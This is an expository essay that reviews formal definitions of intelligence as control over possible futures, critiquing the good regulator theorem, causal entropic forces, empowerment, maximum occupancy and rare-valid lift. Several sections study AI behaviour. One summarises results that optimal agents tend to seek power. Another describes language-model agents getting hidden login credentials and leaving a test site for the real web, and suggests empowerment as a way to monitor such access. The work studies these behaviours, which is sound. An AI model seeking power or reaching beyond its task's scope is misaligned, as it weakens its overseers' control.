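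Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to overlook other ways to control a system. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and is about possible arrangements in a table. The law sets a limit on control but doesn't measure how well a regulator uses the responses it has. It also doesn't specify which outcome to aim for. A boat that is always 20 degrees off course has no variety in its outcomes, so a good regulator must also keep the right outcome constant.

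### Does a regulator need a model?

The good regulator theorem is the best-known attempt to get from regulation to something more like a mind. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that regulating a system requires building a model of it. They drew the corollary that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

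The theorem concerns three sets: events S in the system, responses R by the regulator, and outcomes Z, which depend on both. The events in S have fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event, and it is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its responses by a function h: S → R, so that a given event always gets the same response.

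To prove this, suppose a regulator responds to the same gust in two ways that lead to different outcomes, and that these outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it uses the response that leads to the more likely outcome slightly more often, the probabilities might become 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one response to each event and drop the rest, which makes the response a function of the event.

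This is much weaker than the title suggests. It applies only to the simplest optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby admitted that others can do just as well without being models, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". The function h may also give the same response to every event. If a heavy ship stays on course in any gust with its helm locked, then "leave the helm locked" counts as a model of the wind under the theorem, although it contains no information about the wind. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* notes that "good" here means keeping the outcome regular, not making it desirable. An outcome can have zero entropy and still be bad, as when a pilot runs every ship onto the same rock.

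*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the original paper has more than 1,700 citations. In a post on fixing the theorem, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem's idea of a model applies even to systems that don't use one, so the theorem provides no evidence that models are necessary. On Thobani's account, a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use.

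Virgo and colleagues defend the claim that every good regulator has a model of its environment by changing what it means to have a model. For each internal state of a regulator, an observer can list the states of the environment that can occur alongside it while regulation is working. Suppose a thermostat's "on" state occurs only when the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. The observer can then interpret "on" as a belief that the room is in that range. They proved that these attributed beliefs always change consistently as new observations come in, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment.

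Virgo and colleagues also point out that the model may be trivial. The theorem lets us attribute a belief to a doorstop that regulates a door, but that belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. If even a doorstop has a model, having one is no sign of intelligence, and we would have to ask how much the model depends on what the system has observed. They leave that question for future work.

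The evidence for models is better in agents that pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The model must be more accurate if the agent is to perform better or achieve more complex goals. An earlier version, *General agents need world models*, contrasts this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look around instead of storing a description. Brooks's advice may well suit a robot with one simple job, but a sailor who can plan a route to any harbour has to know something about wind and distance before she leaves.

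### A new reading of the old theorem

In May 2026, *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published an article on the good regulator theorem in an issue on world models in natural and artificial intelligence. In the preprint, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) propose the theorem as a guide to building AI systems with a compressed representation of their surroundings. They want the regulator's states to match the system's one to one, with a further internal model that monitors the interaction.

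They consider cases in which a close match is hard to maintain. In one simulation, information reaches the regulator in irregular bursts, like avalanches on a sandpile, and each burst pushes it away from equilibrium. The regulator recovers only if it has enough time before the next burst. They compare these sudden shifts to an emergency stop on a bicycle, which nobody can prepare for exactly. They also discuss learners that practise a movement under one set of forces, then conflicting ones, then the original ones again. They argue that the temporary mismatch helps the learner cope with a wider range of conditions.

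The preprint's abstract went further, calling modern definitions of intelligence inadequate and suggesting that we view intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation". The published abstract omits this claim, but JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), an announcement from the organisation to which all four authors belong, still describes the article as presenting intelligence this way. The definition needs more work, because the preprint gives no way to rank systems, and the one-to-one match is a stronger condition than the 1970 proof supports, since h can give many events the same response. Alicea and colleagues also warn that a regulator with 20 states can't properly match a system with three. This doesn't follow from Ashby's law, which sets a minimum for the regulator's variety but no maximum, though it may be sensible advice about building models.

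### Predicting a future and getting a better one

Conant and Ashby gave a good reason to care about prediction even if their theorem doesn't establish it. The feedback that warms a cow can't act until its blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A regulator that responds to the causes of errors can in principle prevent them all, rather than having to let some occur before it acts.

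Chen's **Extended Predictive Hypothesis**, of January 2026, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction means simulating actions and their consequences without an outside trigger, as when someone plans a route across a city. Reactive prediction means quickly recognising a pattern and responding to it, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. The ability to benefit, which Chen calls **gainability**, consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be.

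A weather forecasting system isn't intelligent on this definition, because it predicts the weather but gains nothing from doing so. Chen also imagines two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses in advance and makes a fortune by renting them out when everyone needs them. Their predictions are equally good, but the second person is better at using a prediction to improve their future. Winning the lottery by luck doesn't count as intelligence, because the benefit has to come from the prediction.

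Chen suggests testing this in simulated worlds. Testers could control the weather, ask a laundry robot when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, and measure how wet the clothes are at the end. This scores prediction and benefit separately, which is an advantage over a single number. But Chen also says that a system that thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent even if its predictions are poor, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accuracy. Chen's conclusion that AI agents in commercial use aren't intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, is also less convincing now. Models that explore ARC's games without instructions, work out the rules and plan how to win are doing much of what Chen calls spontaneous prediction.

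Agüera y Arcas, who has worked on these questions at Google, connects prediction with control more directly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he sees intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he says that a brain makes predictions "across different possible futures conditional on your own actions" and picks the better future. He thinks a brain would be pointless if its owner couldn't act to change the future. The sailor estimates her reachable set by predicting where she will be at dark if she turns north and where she will be if she turns south, and then she chooses between them.

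In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas extends the idea to life. At Google he let random bytes interact in a programming language with eight instructions, and after a few million interactions, programs appeared that copied themselves and grew more complex. A program that copies itself influences the future by making more copies of itself likely, but that doesn't show that it predicts anything. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for his account of how life could begin than for his definition of intelligence.

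### Choices that change the answer

Anyone who uses a trajectory-based definition has to choose a baseline. We assumed that the sailor's boat would drift without her, but we could have compared her with a boat at anchor, a boat with its tiller tied or an average sailor. If a boat with a tied tiller would reach South Bay 90 per cent of the time, her 95 per cent is no longer impressive.

The time horizon matters just as much. The trip to North Bay takes three and a half hours, so if the sailor drifts for an hour, she can no longer get there before dark if she started with four hours of daylight, but she still can if she started with eight. Over a longer horizon, it also becomes worthwhile to make preparations, such as mending the sail, that look like wasted effort over an hour.

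The result also depends on how much detail we record. If we record only whether the boat is in a harbour at dark, the two harbours count as one outcome, and losing North Bay makes no difference. If we record the position of every drop of spray, someone who splashes the water at random greatly affects which trajectory occurs. Ashby noted that we can treat a thirsty animal's future as one of two outcomes, relief or death, or as a long sequence of states, depending on what we want to study.

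We also have to decide which futures count. The boat can sink in thousands of ways, and a sailor who makes them all reachable hasn't become more intelligent. One recent measure, rare-valid lift, counts only futures that are unlikely under the baseline but still meet some standard of validity. Ashby restricted "living mouse" to certain states based on what is "practical and convenient". Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer supplies the good set and must also decide where the agent ends and its environment begins.

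Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to make these choices less arbitrary. One could study every possible boundary and goal, score the options numerically and prefer the better ones, or take the good set to be all the states in which the system still exists. The last approach works quite well for a mouse, but it ignores most of what people want, and it fails for a firefighter who knowingly risks death to save someone.

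### A thermostat and a river

Suppose that on a winter day an unheated room would have a 1 per cent chance of staying between 19 and 25 degrees, and a thermostat connected to a heater raises this to 98 per cent. If the score is the probability of a good future, the thermostat scores higher than the sailor, who gets to South Bay only 95 per cent of the time. To avoid this result, a definition has to cover many kinds of future and disturbance. The thermostat can only turn the heater on or off, so it can do nothing about a heatwave. It also can't protect its own options, because it can't stop anyone from unplugging it. That suggests giving it a very low score, but not necessarily zero. Someone must then decide which other futures to include and how to weight them, much as Legg and Hutter had to weight environments.

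A river is harder to classify than a thermostat. It reaches the sea from almost anywhere in its valley, flows round rocks, and rises behind a dam until it spills over. Its trajectories converge on one result despite many disturbances, which looks like regulation. But we can disconnect a thermostat and see what the room does without it, whereas a river has no comparable part to disconnect. If the passive baseline is water flowing downhill, the river's behaviour is the baseline, so the river doesn't change the probability of any outcome and has no control.

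If the baseline is a valley with no river, the answer is completely different, because the river carves a gorge, moves millions of tonnes of mud and makes farming possible for miles around. I think the downhill baseline is better, since we are asking what a system adds to ordinary physics by responding to information. But that reason already assumes a view of what intelligence is, and we couldn't have chosen that baseline from the probabilities alone.

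## Is keeping many futures open a form of intelligence?

Several researchers have built theories of behaviour entirely on keeping futures open, without giving the agent any goal or reward. Their theories differ in how they measure openness, and these differences matter a great deal.

### A push towards more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, looked for a physical link between intelligence and entropy. Physicists usually calculate entropy for the present state of a system, such as the molecules in a gas. Wissner-Gross and Freer calculated it for future paths instead. They took the present state x, considered every path the system might follow during the next τ seconds, and used the probability of each path to define the **causal path entropy**:

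S(x, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. (The original has an integral instead of a sum, because the paths are continuous.) If all the paths are equally likely, the entropy depends only on how many there are, and a position with 64 paths has twice the entropy of one with eight.

The **causal entropic force** then pushes the system in whichever direction raises this entropy fastest:

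F = T ∇S

∇S is the slope of the entropy, and T sets the strength of the force. In practice, the force is an average of the small random kicks the system might receive next, with more weight given to kicks that lead to more diverse paths.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four mechanical systems. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls. In another, a cart swung its hanging pole upright and balanced it, because an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle.

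The other two simulations imitated tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees, crows and elephants. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc represented the animal, and a small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had access to one end of a string. They lined up, pushed down on both ends together and pulled a third disc within reach. The path entropy covers the movements of every object, including those the force doesn't act on, so freeing a stuck disc makes many new paths possible.

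### What the simulations started with

Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that these were the first successes on such tests "using only a simple physical process", but the results also depended on how they set up each system. They chose which objects the force acted on (only the cart, in the pole simulation). They needed walls, because the force vanishes if the surroundings are the same everywhere. They also needed a force strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and a long enough time horizon. In the pole simulation, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

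In the tool-use puzzle, the tool was already the right size for the tube. In the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. (They also staggered the starting positions, which made the task harder.)

Most importantly, they supplied the knowledge of how everything would move. The force depends on the probabilities of all the future paths, and a real crow would have to learn how wires and tubes behave before it could estimate those probabilities. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might sample possible futures from a learned model of their world. If so, much of what we would call the crow's intelligence is in the model, and the theory doesn't explain how the crow learns it.

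### Does the force exist?

Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the force should be zero in the systems that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated. Suppose random pushes move a robot one square left or right every second on an endless floor. Over ten seconds it can take 1,024 equally likely paths, which gives 10 bits of entropy. The number of paths is the same from every starting square, so no direction leads to higher entropy.

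Kappen proved this for a large class of systems. If time advances in steps and the next state depends only on the present one, the path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. The noise in these simulations is bell-shaped, so the uncertainty added at each step depends only on how widely the noise spreads. If the spread is the same in every state, every starting point has the same path entropy, however complicated the other forces are.

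Kappen sets out the proof's limits. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite, so the system's paths have to be compared with those of a reference motion, much like a passive baseline, and Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't specified one. Walls that absorb particles could create a force, but the simulated walls were elastic, and in Kappen's view a bounce only produces the mirror image of a path. Hidden variables could also create a force, which might explain the tool use and the cooperation, but not the particle in the box or the balanced pole.

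So the published formula doesn't seem to explain the published behaviour of at least the two simpler systems. The general idea still works on a grid where walls remove some of the available moves, because the number of possible paths there does vary from place to place.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, mainly disputed priority, pointing out that similar equations had appeared in Canessa's own simpler model in 2004. Canessa also called the claim about maximising the diversity of paths "only partially true" on the grounds that another formalism can describe such systems, but this is a weak objection.

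The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in *The New Yorker*. In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Ball (2013) recounts that one of their criticisms was that the physics was made up, since real particles don't look ahead. Ball replied that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under a different law. But Ball came to share Marcus and Davis's scepticism after watching a promotional video in which Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, said its software could make money trading stocks "without being told to do so". Ball fairly distinguishes the sober paper from the video, but Marcus and Davis's point still limits what we can learn about intelligence from the paper, because a law that particles don't obey can't explain how crows came to behave as if they obeyed it.

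Researchers have continued to use causal path entropy, some more ambitiously than others. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies it to the choices animals make in groups, and *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) uses it to steer simulated agents. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) calls the original claim controversial and uses the entropy only to describe how many ways forward someone has, for example in a model of a poverty trap.

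### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that separates what an agent controls from what merely happens to it. **Empowerment** is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, compare it to a rule of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who resolved always to act so as to increase the number of choices. In symbols,

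empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid of squares can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If it senses its position exactly and nothing is random, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach. In the open, one action can take it to any of five squares. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three. Two actions give 25 sequences, but many end on the same square.

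| | In the open | In a corner |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | 5 squares, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | 3 squares, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| **Two steps** | 13 squares, log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits | 6 squares, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment therefore moves out of the corner. If the floor is so slippery that the robot slides to a random square whatever it does, its path entropy is high because its future is still varied. But its empowerment is zero, because its actions don't affect where it ends up. Empowerment also depends on what the robot can sense. If at the end it can observe only whether its bumper has hit something, its empowerment can't exceed one bit, however large the flat is.

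Salge and colleagues used empowerment to control agents in a simulated world of blocks, similar to the game *Minecraft*. Agents with different bodies rearranged the blocks in recognisably different ways. When the world contained hazards, the agent first made sure it would survive and then made more of the world accessible to itself, although nobody had given it either task.

The problem with empowerment as a measure of intelligence, though, is that it describes what an agent could do from where it is, and Salge and colleagues stress that the agent needn't do any of it. A robot with an excellent cleaning program and one with a useless program have the same empowerment on the same square, just as the expert and the novice had the same reachable set in the same boat.

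### Estimating empowerment in language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, dropped the maximum from the definition. Their **effective empowerment** depends on how the agent behaves, because it measures how much information the agent's actual choice of action carries about a later state. They trained a neural network to estimate this from transcripts, in which different sentences may describe the same situation. The estimate uses no goals or scores, so they could check whether it predicts success.

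Song and colleagues found that agents had more effective empowerment in two puzzles when they reasoned step by step. In a puzzle with movable boxes, the figure was 0.19 bits with this reasoning and 0.01 without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, it was 0.29 with reasoning and 0.09 without. They also compared four models on WebArena, a test of web browsing. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the test's four areas, but only 0.39 when they pooled all the results.

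They also hid a website's login details on another page. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The second score can be negative because it is an approximate estimate; true mutual information can't be negative on average. The measure might therefore help someone monitoring an agent notice when it gains access to something important, without having to list every such event in advance.

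On WebArena's shopping tasks, where the agents had to reason about prices, agents with higher empowerment weren't more successful. One model often left the test site for the real Reddit, where it reached many new pages, so its empowerment was high although it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, the smallest models invented invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages raised their empowerment scores.

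Another problem with the definition is that a flawless agent with one fixed goal would score zero if it always took the same action in a given state, because knowing the action would add nothing to knowing the state. Song and colleagues kept their agents' actions varied by giving them many goals, but the score then depends partly on which goals the tester chooses.

### Using the options instead of saving them

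An agent that maximises empowerment tends to find a good position and stay near it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, found that such an agent shuttled between the middle of a room and a source of food. They proposed the **maximum occupancy principle**, on which an agent tries to live through as wide a variety of actions and states as it can. The value of a state s is

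V(s) = expected sum of γᵗ × [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)]

The first term rewards the agent for varying its actions, and the second rewards it for actions with unpredictable results. The weights α and β set the balance between them, and γ discounts future rewards.

If α is 1 and β is 0, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state that the action leads to. Suppose our robot's battery is nearly flat. One direction leads to the charger and a future worth 10. The other leads to a dead battery and a future worth 0, because a dead robot can only stay where it is. Ignoring the discount, the robot is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely to go to the charger. With a full battery, both directions may lead to futures worth 10, and the robot then chooses between them with equal probability. Its behaviour looks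 playful until its survival is at stake, when it starts to look purposeful, although nobody has given it a goal.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations. A mouse lured a cat round an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. In other simulations, a cart swung its pole from side to side, and a four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin.

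*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent could check for it only by visiting. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. An active inference agent, which tries to stay in preferred states and reduce its uncertainty, made the trip only 3.8 times per thousand steps when its settings gave it a similar lifespan. The empowerment agent stayed near one corner too, but it could look only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight steps away, so this part of the comparison wasn't quite fair.

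### Where the will to live comes from

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all maximise entropy under constraints. Empowerment requires the variety to be controllable. Active inference specifies the conditions the agent must stay in. Kiefer also finds a constraint on the maximum occupancy agent, which seems to have none, in the way its designer divides the world into actions and states. This division gives the agent an implicit "survival instinct".

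The robot, for example, avoids a flat battery because its designer has decided that a dead robot has one action and one state for ever. Suppose the designer instead counts everything that might happen to a dead robot, such as children kicking it about or someone taking it to a repair shop or a rubbish tip. If β is above zero, the robot's future could then count as more varied if it died than if it kept cleaning the hall.

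Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed a milder version of this. With β above zero, their agents could be drawn to a noisy room where their movements were random whatever action they chose, although agents that looked far enough ahead spent less time there because they needed reliable food. In an open space without such constraints, the best way to maximise occupancy is to move at random. Entropy alone therefore doesn't distinguish an intelligent agent from one that moves at random, and much of the interesting behaviour comes from the constraints.

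### Options as a means

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's cleaning program is replaced with one that maximises empowerment. The robot would go to the middle of the largest room and stay there without cleaning, returning to its charger when the battery runs low. It would have many options but never use them. With a program that maximises occupancy, it would use its options constantly, taking a different route round the flat each time, but it would pick up dust only by accident because nothing in the program rewards finishing a task.

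*Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) starts from causal entropic forces and adds a separate reward function, which the original theory lacks. In its version of the cart and pole, pushing the cart the right way leads to more futures and to better ones, as scored by the reward function. It defines intelligence by how well an agent's search and decisions match the rewards available. Adding rewards can make the robot clean, but it also makes the theory another account of intelligence as achieving goals.

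Keeping options open still helps with most goals, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Suppose a robot can turn left and reach room A, or turn right and then settle in either B or C. If we place a reward in one of the three rooms, turning right is best for two of the three placements. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved roughly that if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, then however we assign rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour turning right as favour turning left.

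"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's **power** in a state as the average reward it could obtain from that state by acting optimally, across many possible reward functions. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that can reach only one room can expect 1/2, while one that can choose between two can expect 2/3. The paper uses this measure instead of empowerment because empowerment can give two states the same score even when one of them gives the agent more control over what happens along the way.

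The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. It counts rearrangements of the rewards without weighting them by how likely they are, although designers don't choose rewards at random. Seeking power also isn't always best. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen when a hall leads to three rooms but a shortcut reaches two of them sooner.

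Salge and colleagues defend empowerment in similar terms, as a drive that benefits an organism in many situations, even when the organism has no particular task. Both arguments give a good reason to build such a drive into an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need. But in both, options are valuable because of what the agent might later do with them. If the robot learns that the reward is in room A, it should turn left and permanently give up B and C, whereas a program that only kept its options open would still turn right.

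## Can control over improbable futures be measured?

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, June 2026) proposes that a system is intelligent to the extent that it raises the probability of futures that would be unlikely without it but still meet some standard. This scores what a system makes happen, so a robot could get credit for cleaning the floor, which it would not under a measure based only on keeping its options open.

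### Rare-valid lift

The **passive law**, P₀, is the passive baseline under another name. The **induced law**, P, gives the probability of each trajectory when the system acts. V is a set of valid futures whose total probability under the passive law is a small number, δ. The **rare-valid lift** is the fractional rise in the probability of V:

**lift = (P(V) − δ) / δ**

Suppose δ is one in a million and the system always brings about one of the futures in V. Then the lift is (1 − 0.000001) / 0.000001, or 999,999. A system that changes nothing scores zero, and one that makes the futures in V impossible scores −1, the lowest possible score.

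Chattopadhyay focuses on rare futures because moving probability between common ones is a weak test of what a system can do. The futures must also be valid because noise produces improbable results too. If someone spills a bag of rice, the exact arrangement of the grains is extremely improbable, but it isn't evidence of skill. "Valid" may mean physically possible for a gas, alive for an organism, or coherent, true and relevant for a piece of writing.

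In the flat with 16 squares, each square has a one-in-four chance of being clean without the robot, so the chance of a spotless floor is about one in 4.3 billion. A robot that always leaves the floor spotless has a lift of about 4.3 billion. Adding 1 to the lift and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 32 bits, which is Yudkowsky's optimisation power for the same floor and baseline.

Unlike optimisation power, lift has a sharp threshold. A robot that always leaves one square dirty scores −1. If we accept one dirty square, both robots score about 88 million. Chattopadhyay also gives a version in which each future has a validity score between 0 and 1, which would soften the threshold.

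Lifts are hard to compare when δ differs. A system that succeeds 1 per cent of the time at a task with a baseline probability of one in a billion has a lift of about 10 million, ten times that of the system that never fails at its one-in-a-million task. That ranking may be right if the first task is much harder, but a low baseline probability doesn't guarantee difficulty, as Legg's smooth hill showed.

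### Does high lift require self-simulation?

Chattopadhyay also claims that intelligence requires **recursive self-simulation**, a model of the world that includes the system itself, its possible actions and what it will know later. For example, a sailor planning a trip might imagine herself an hour from now, when she will have seen which way the wind has turned and can choose again. Two theorems are supposed to connect this ability with lift.

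They use a quantity called **fidelity**. The system's simulation flags certain futures as valid, rare and worth aiming for. Fidelity is the share of V, weighted by baseline probability, that the simulation flags. Theorem 1 assumes that a policy can multiply the probability of a flagged future by at most α, and that it can't raise the probability of an unflagged valid future at all. It follows that

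**lift ≤ (α − 1) × fidelity**

If α is 1,000 and fidelity is 0.1, the lift is at most 99.9. Suppose V has a baseline probability of 0.000001. The flagged tenth has a probability of 0.0000001, which the policy can raise to 0.0001. The other nine tenths stay at 0.0000009. The total is 0.0001009, which is 100.9 times the baseline, and subtracting one gives a lift of 99.9.

Theorem 2 is a near-converse. If the simulation contains a policy that multiplies the probability of flagged futures by at least α and that of the other valid futures by at least β, the lift is at least α × fidelity + β × (1 − fidelity) − 1. If α is 1,000 and β is zero, a fidelity of 0.9 guarantees a lift of at least 899, and this minimum approaches 999 as fidelity approaches 1.

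The proofs are correct, but the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. If only flagged futures can become more likely, a system that flags few of them can't achieve much. Real systems needn't obey this rule. Ashby's tortoise is much more likely to survive a dog's bite because of its shell, which doesn't simulate the dog. A robot with no map may reliably find its charger by following the walls.

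The theorems also limit only the lift that a system's own model predicts in simulation. Chattopadhyay calls this predicted lift intelligence potential and distinguishes it from the lift that the system achieves in the world. A wall-following robot has no such model, so the theorems don't limit what it achieves.

The mathematics also doesn't require the simulation to include the system itself. Fidelity only compares two sets of futures and ignores false alarms, so a simulation that flags every possible future has a perfect fidelity of 1. Chattopadhyay treats false alarms in a separate theorem, which adds an entropy penalty for them. False alarms also leave less probability for the valid futures. Suppose the valid futures have a total baseline probability of one in a million, and the system mistakenly flags others with a total of nine in a million. If it multiplies the probabilities of all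 the flagged futures by the same factor, that factor can't exceed 100,000, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The valid futures then happen at most 10 per cent of the time.

Theorem 2 assumes that an effective policy exists, but finding one is often the hard part. Someone could recognise every safe way of arriving in South Bay and still not know how to sail. Chattopadhyay acknowledges this by describing self-simulation as necessary and nearly sufficient only "under the stated assumptions". Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals is better evidence that such agents need models, because it derives the model from the agent's success.

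### A demon, an expert writer and GPT-5

Maxwell's demon has the largest lifts in the paper. It is an imaginary being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens and closes a tiny door between two chambers. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it makes one chamber hot and the other cold, which almost never happens in a gas left alone.

Physicists can estimate how rarely it would happen by using a fluctuation theorem. Under this theorem, a change that raises entropy by ΔS is about e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as the matching change that lowers it by ΔS, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Chattopadhyay takes a drop of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin, tiny by everyday standards. Dividing it by k gives about 7,243, so the gas has a probability of roughly e⁻⁷²⁴³, or 10⁻³¹⁴⁶, of doing this by itself. A demon that makes it happen every time has a lift of about 10³¹⁴⁶. This leaves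 out the resources any real demon would need to measure the molecules, store the results and erase them.

| System | Where the figure comes from | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Gas left alone | Induced law equals passive law | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | Assumed to multiply the probability by 2 to 100 | 1 to 99 |
| Repeated control | Assumed to double the probability 7 to 10 times | 127 to 1,023 |
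| GPT-5 writing a sentence | Human figure, adjusted for entropy | 6.25 × 10¹³ |
| Expert human writing a sentence | Estimated counts of sentences | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maxwell's demon | Entropy drop of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin | about 10³¹⁴⁶ |

The figures for the two controllers are assumptions, not measurements of any device, and the figures for writing rest on more steps. Chattopadhyay starts from an estimate of about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of roughly 3 to 20 words, and the baseline picks one at random. A sentence is valid only if it is exemplary, which might mean that it is original, is memorable or has literary force. Two thousand fine books of 5,000 sentences each give ten million exemplary sentences, so the baseline probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Chattopadhyay then assumes that an expert who is producing exemplary text succeeds practically every time. This is true by definition,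 but it isn't evidence of how often experts produce such text.

Chattopadhyay compared entropy rates, which measure how unpredictable each character is, given the ones before it. The estimate was 0.77 bits per character for 4,341 long texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and 0.74 for 197 long pieces of prose by GPT-5. Over a sentence of 100 characters, the difference adds up to 3 bits. Chattopadhyay therefore gives GPT-5 an eighth of the human's chance of writing an exemplary sentence, though nobody judged whether any of GPT-5's sentences were exemplary.

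This isn't good evidence that people write better than GPT-5. The gap of 0.03 bits is small compared with the standard deviations between texts, which are 0.12 for the books and 0.08 for GPT-5. Using the median for the books instead of the mean would halve GPT-5's score. More importantly, unpredictable writing needn't be good. Someone typing letters and spaces completely at random produces about 4.75 bits per character. By the same calculation, the random typist would be about 2³⁹⁸ times as likely as the expert to write an exemplary sentence, which is impossible because the expert's probability is already close to 1.

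The paper itself warns against confusing entropy with lift. It predicts that raising a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, will first increase lift and then reduce it, because the output is valid but generic at low temperatures and unusual but often nonsensical at high ones. Testing this prediction would be a much better experiment, especially with computer programs or proofs, where software can check validity.

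### What else changes the score?

The expert's score depends heavily on the baseline, even if the expert writes the same sentences each time. If the baseline typed 100 characters at random, rather than picking a sentence that makes sense, the same ten million targets would give the expert a lift of about 10¹³⁶. Chattopadhyay also allows a weaker language model as a baseline. If one in a thousand of that model's sentences were exemplary, the expert's lift would be 999.

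Chattopadhyay replies that choices like these make the measurement meaningful, but concedes that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress lift. The reply is reasonable if everyone uses the same baseline and states it. It doesn't support the universal scale Chattopadhyay hopes for, because a demon's lift is measured against an undisturbed gas and a writer's against random sentences.

A related measure has the same problem. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) define biological intelligence as search efficiency, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the effort a random walk would need to the effort the organism uses. They modelled how amoebas follow chemicals and how flatworms regrow their heads after exposure to barium, and found the organisms to be between 200 and 10²¹ times as efficient as a random walk. A random walk is a clear baseline but a weak one. If a simple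 search rule needed only a thousandth of the random walk's effort, the organism's advantage over that rule would be a thousandth of its advantage over the random walk.

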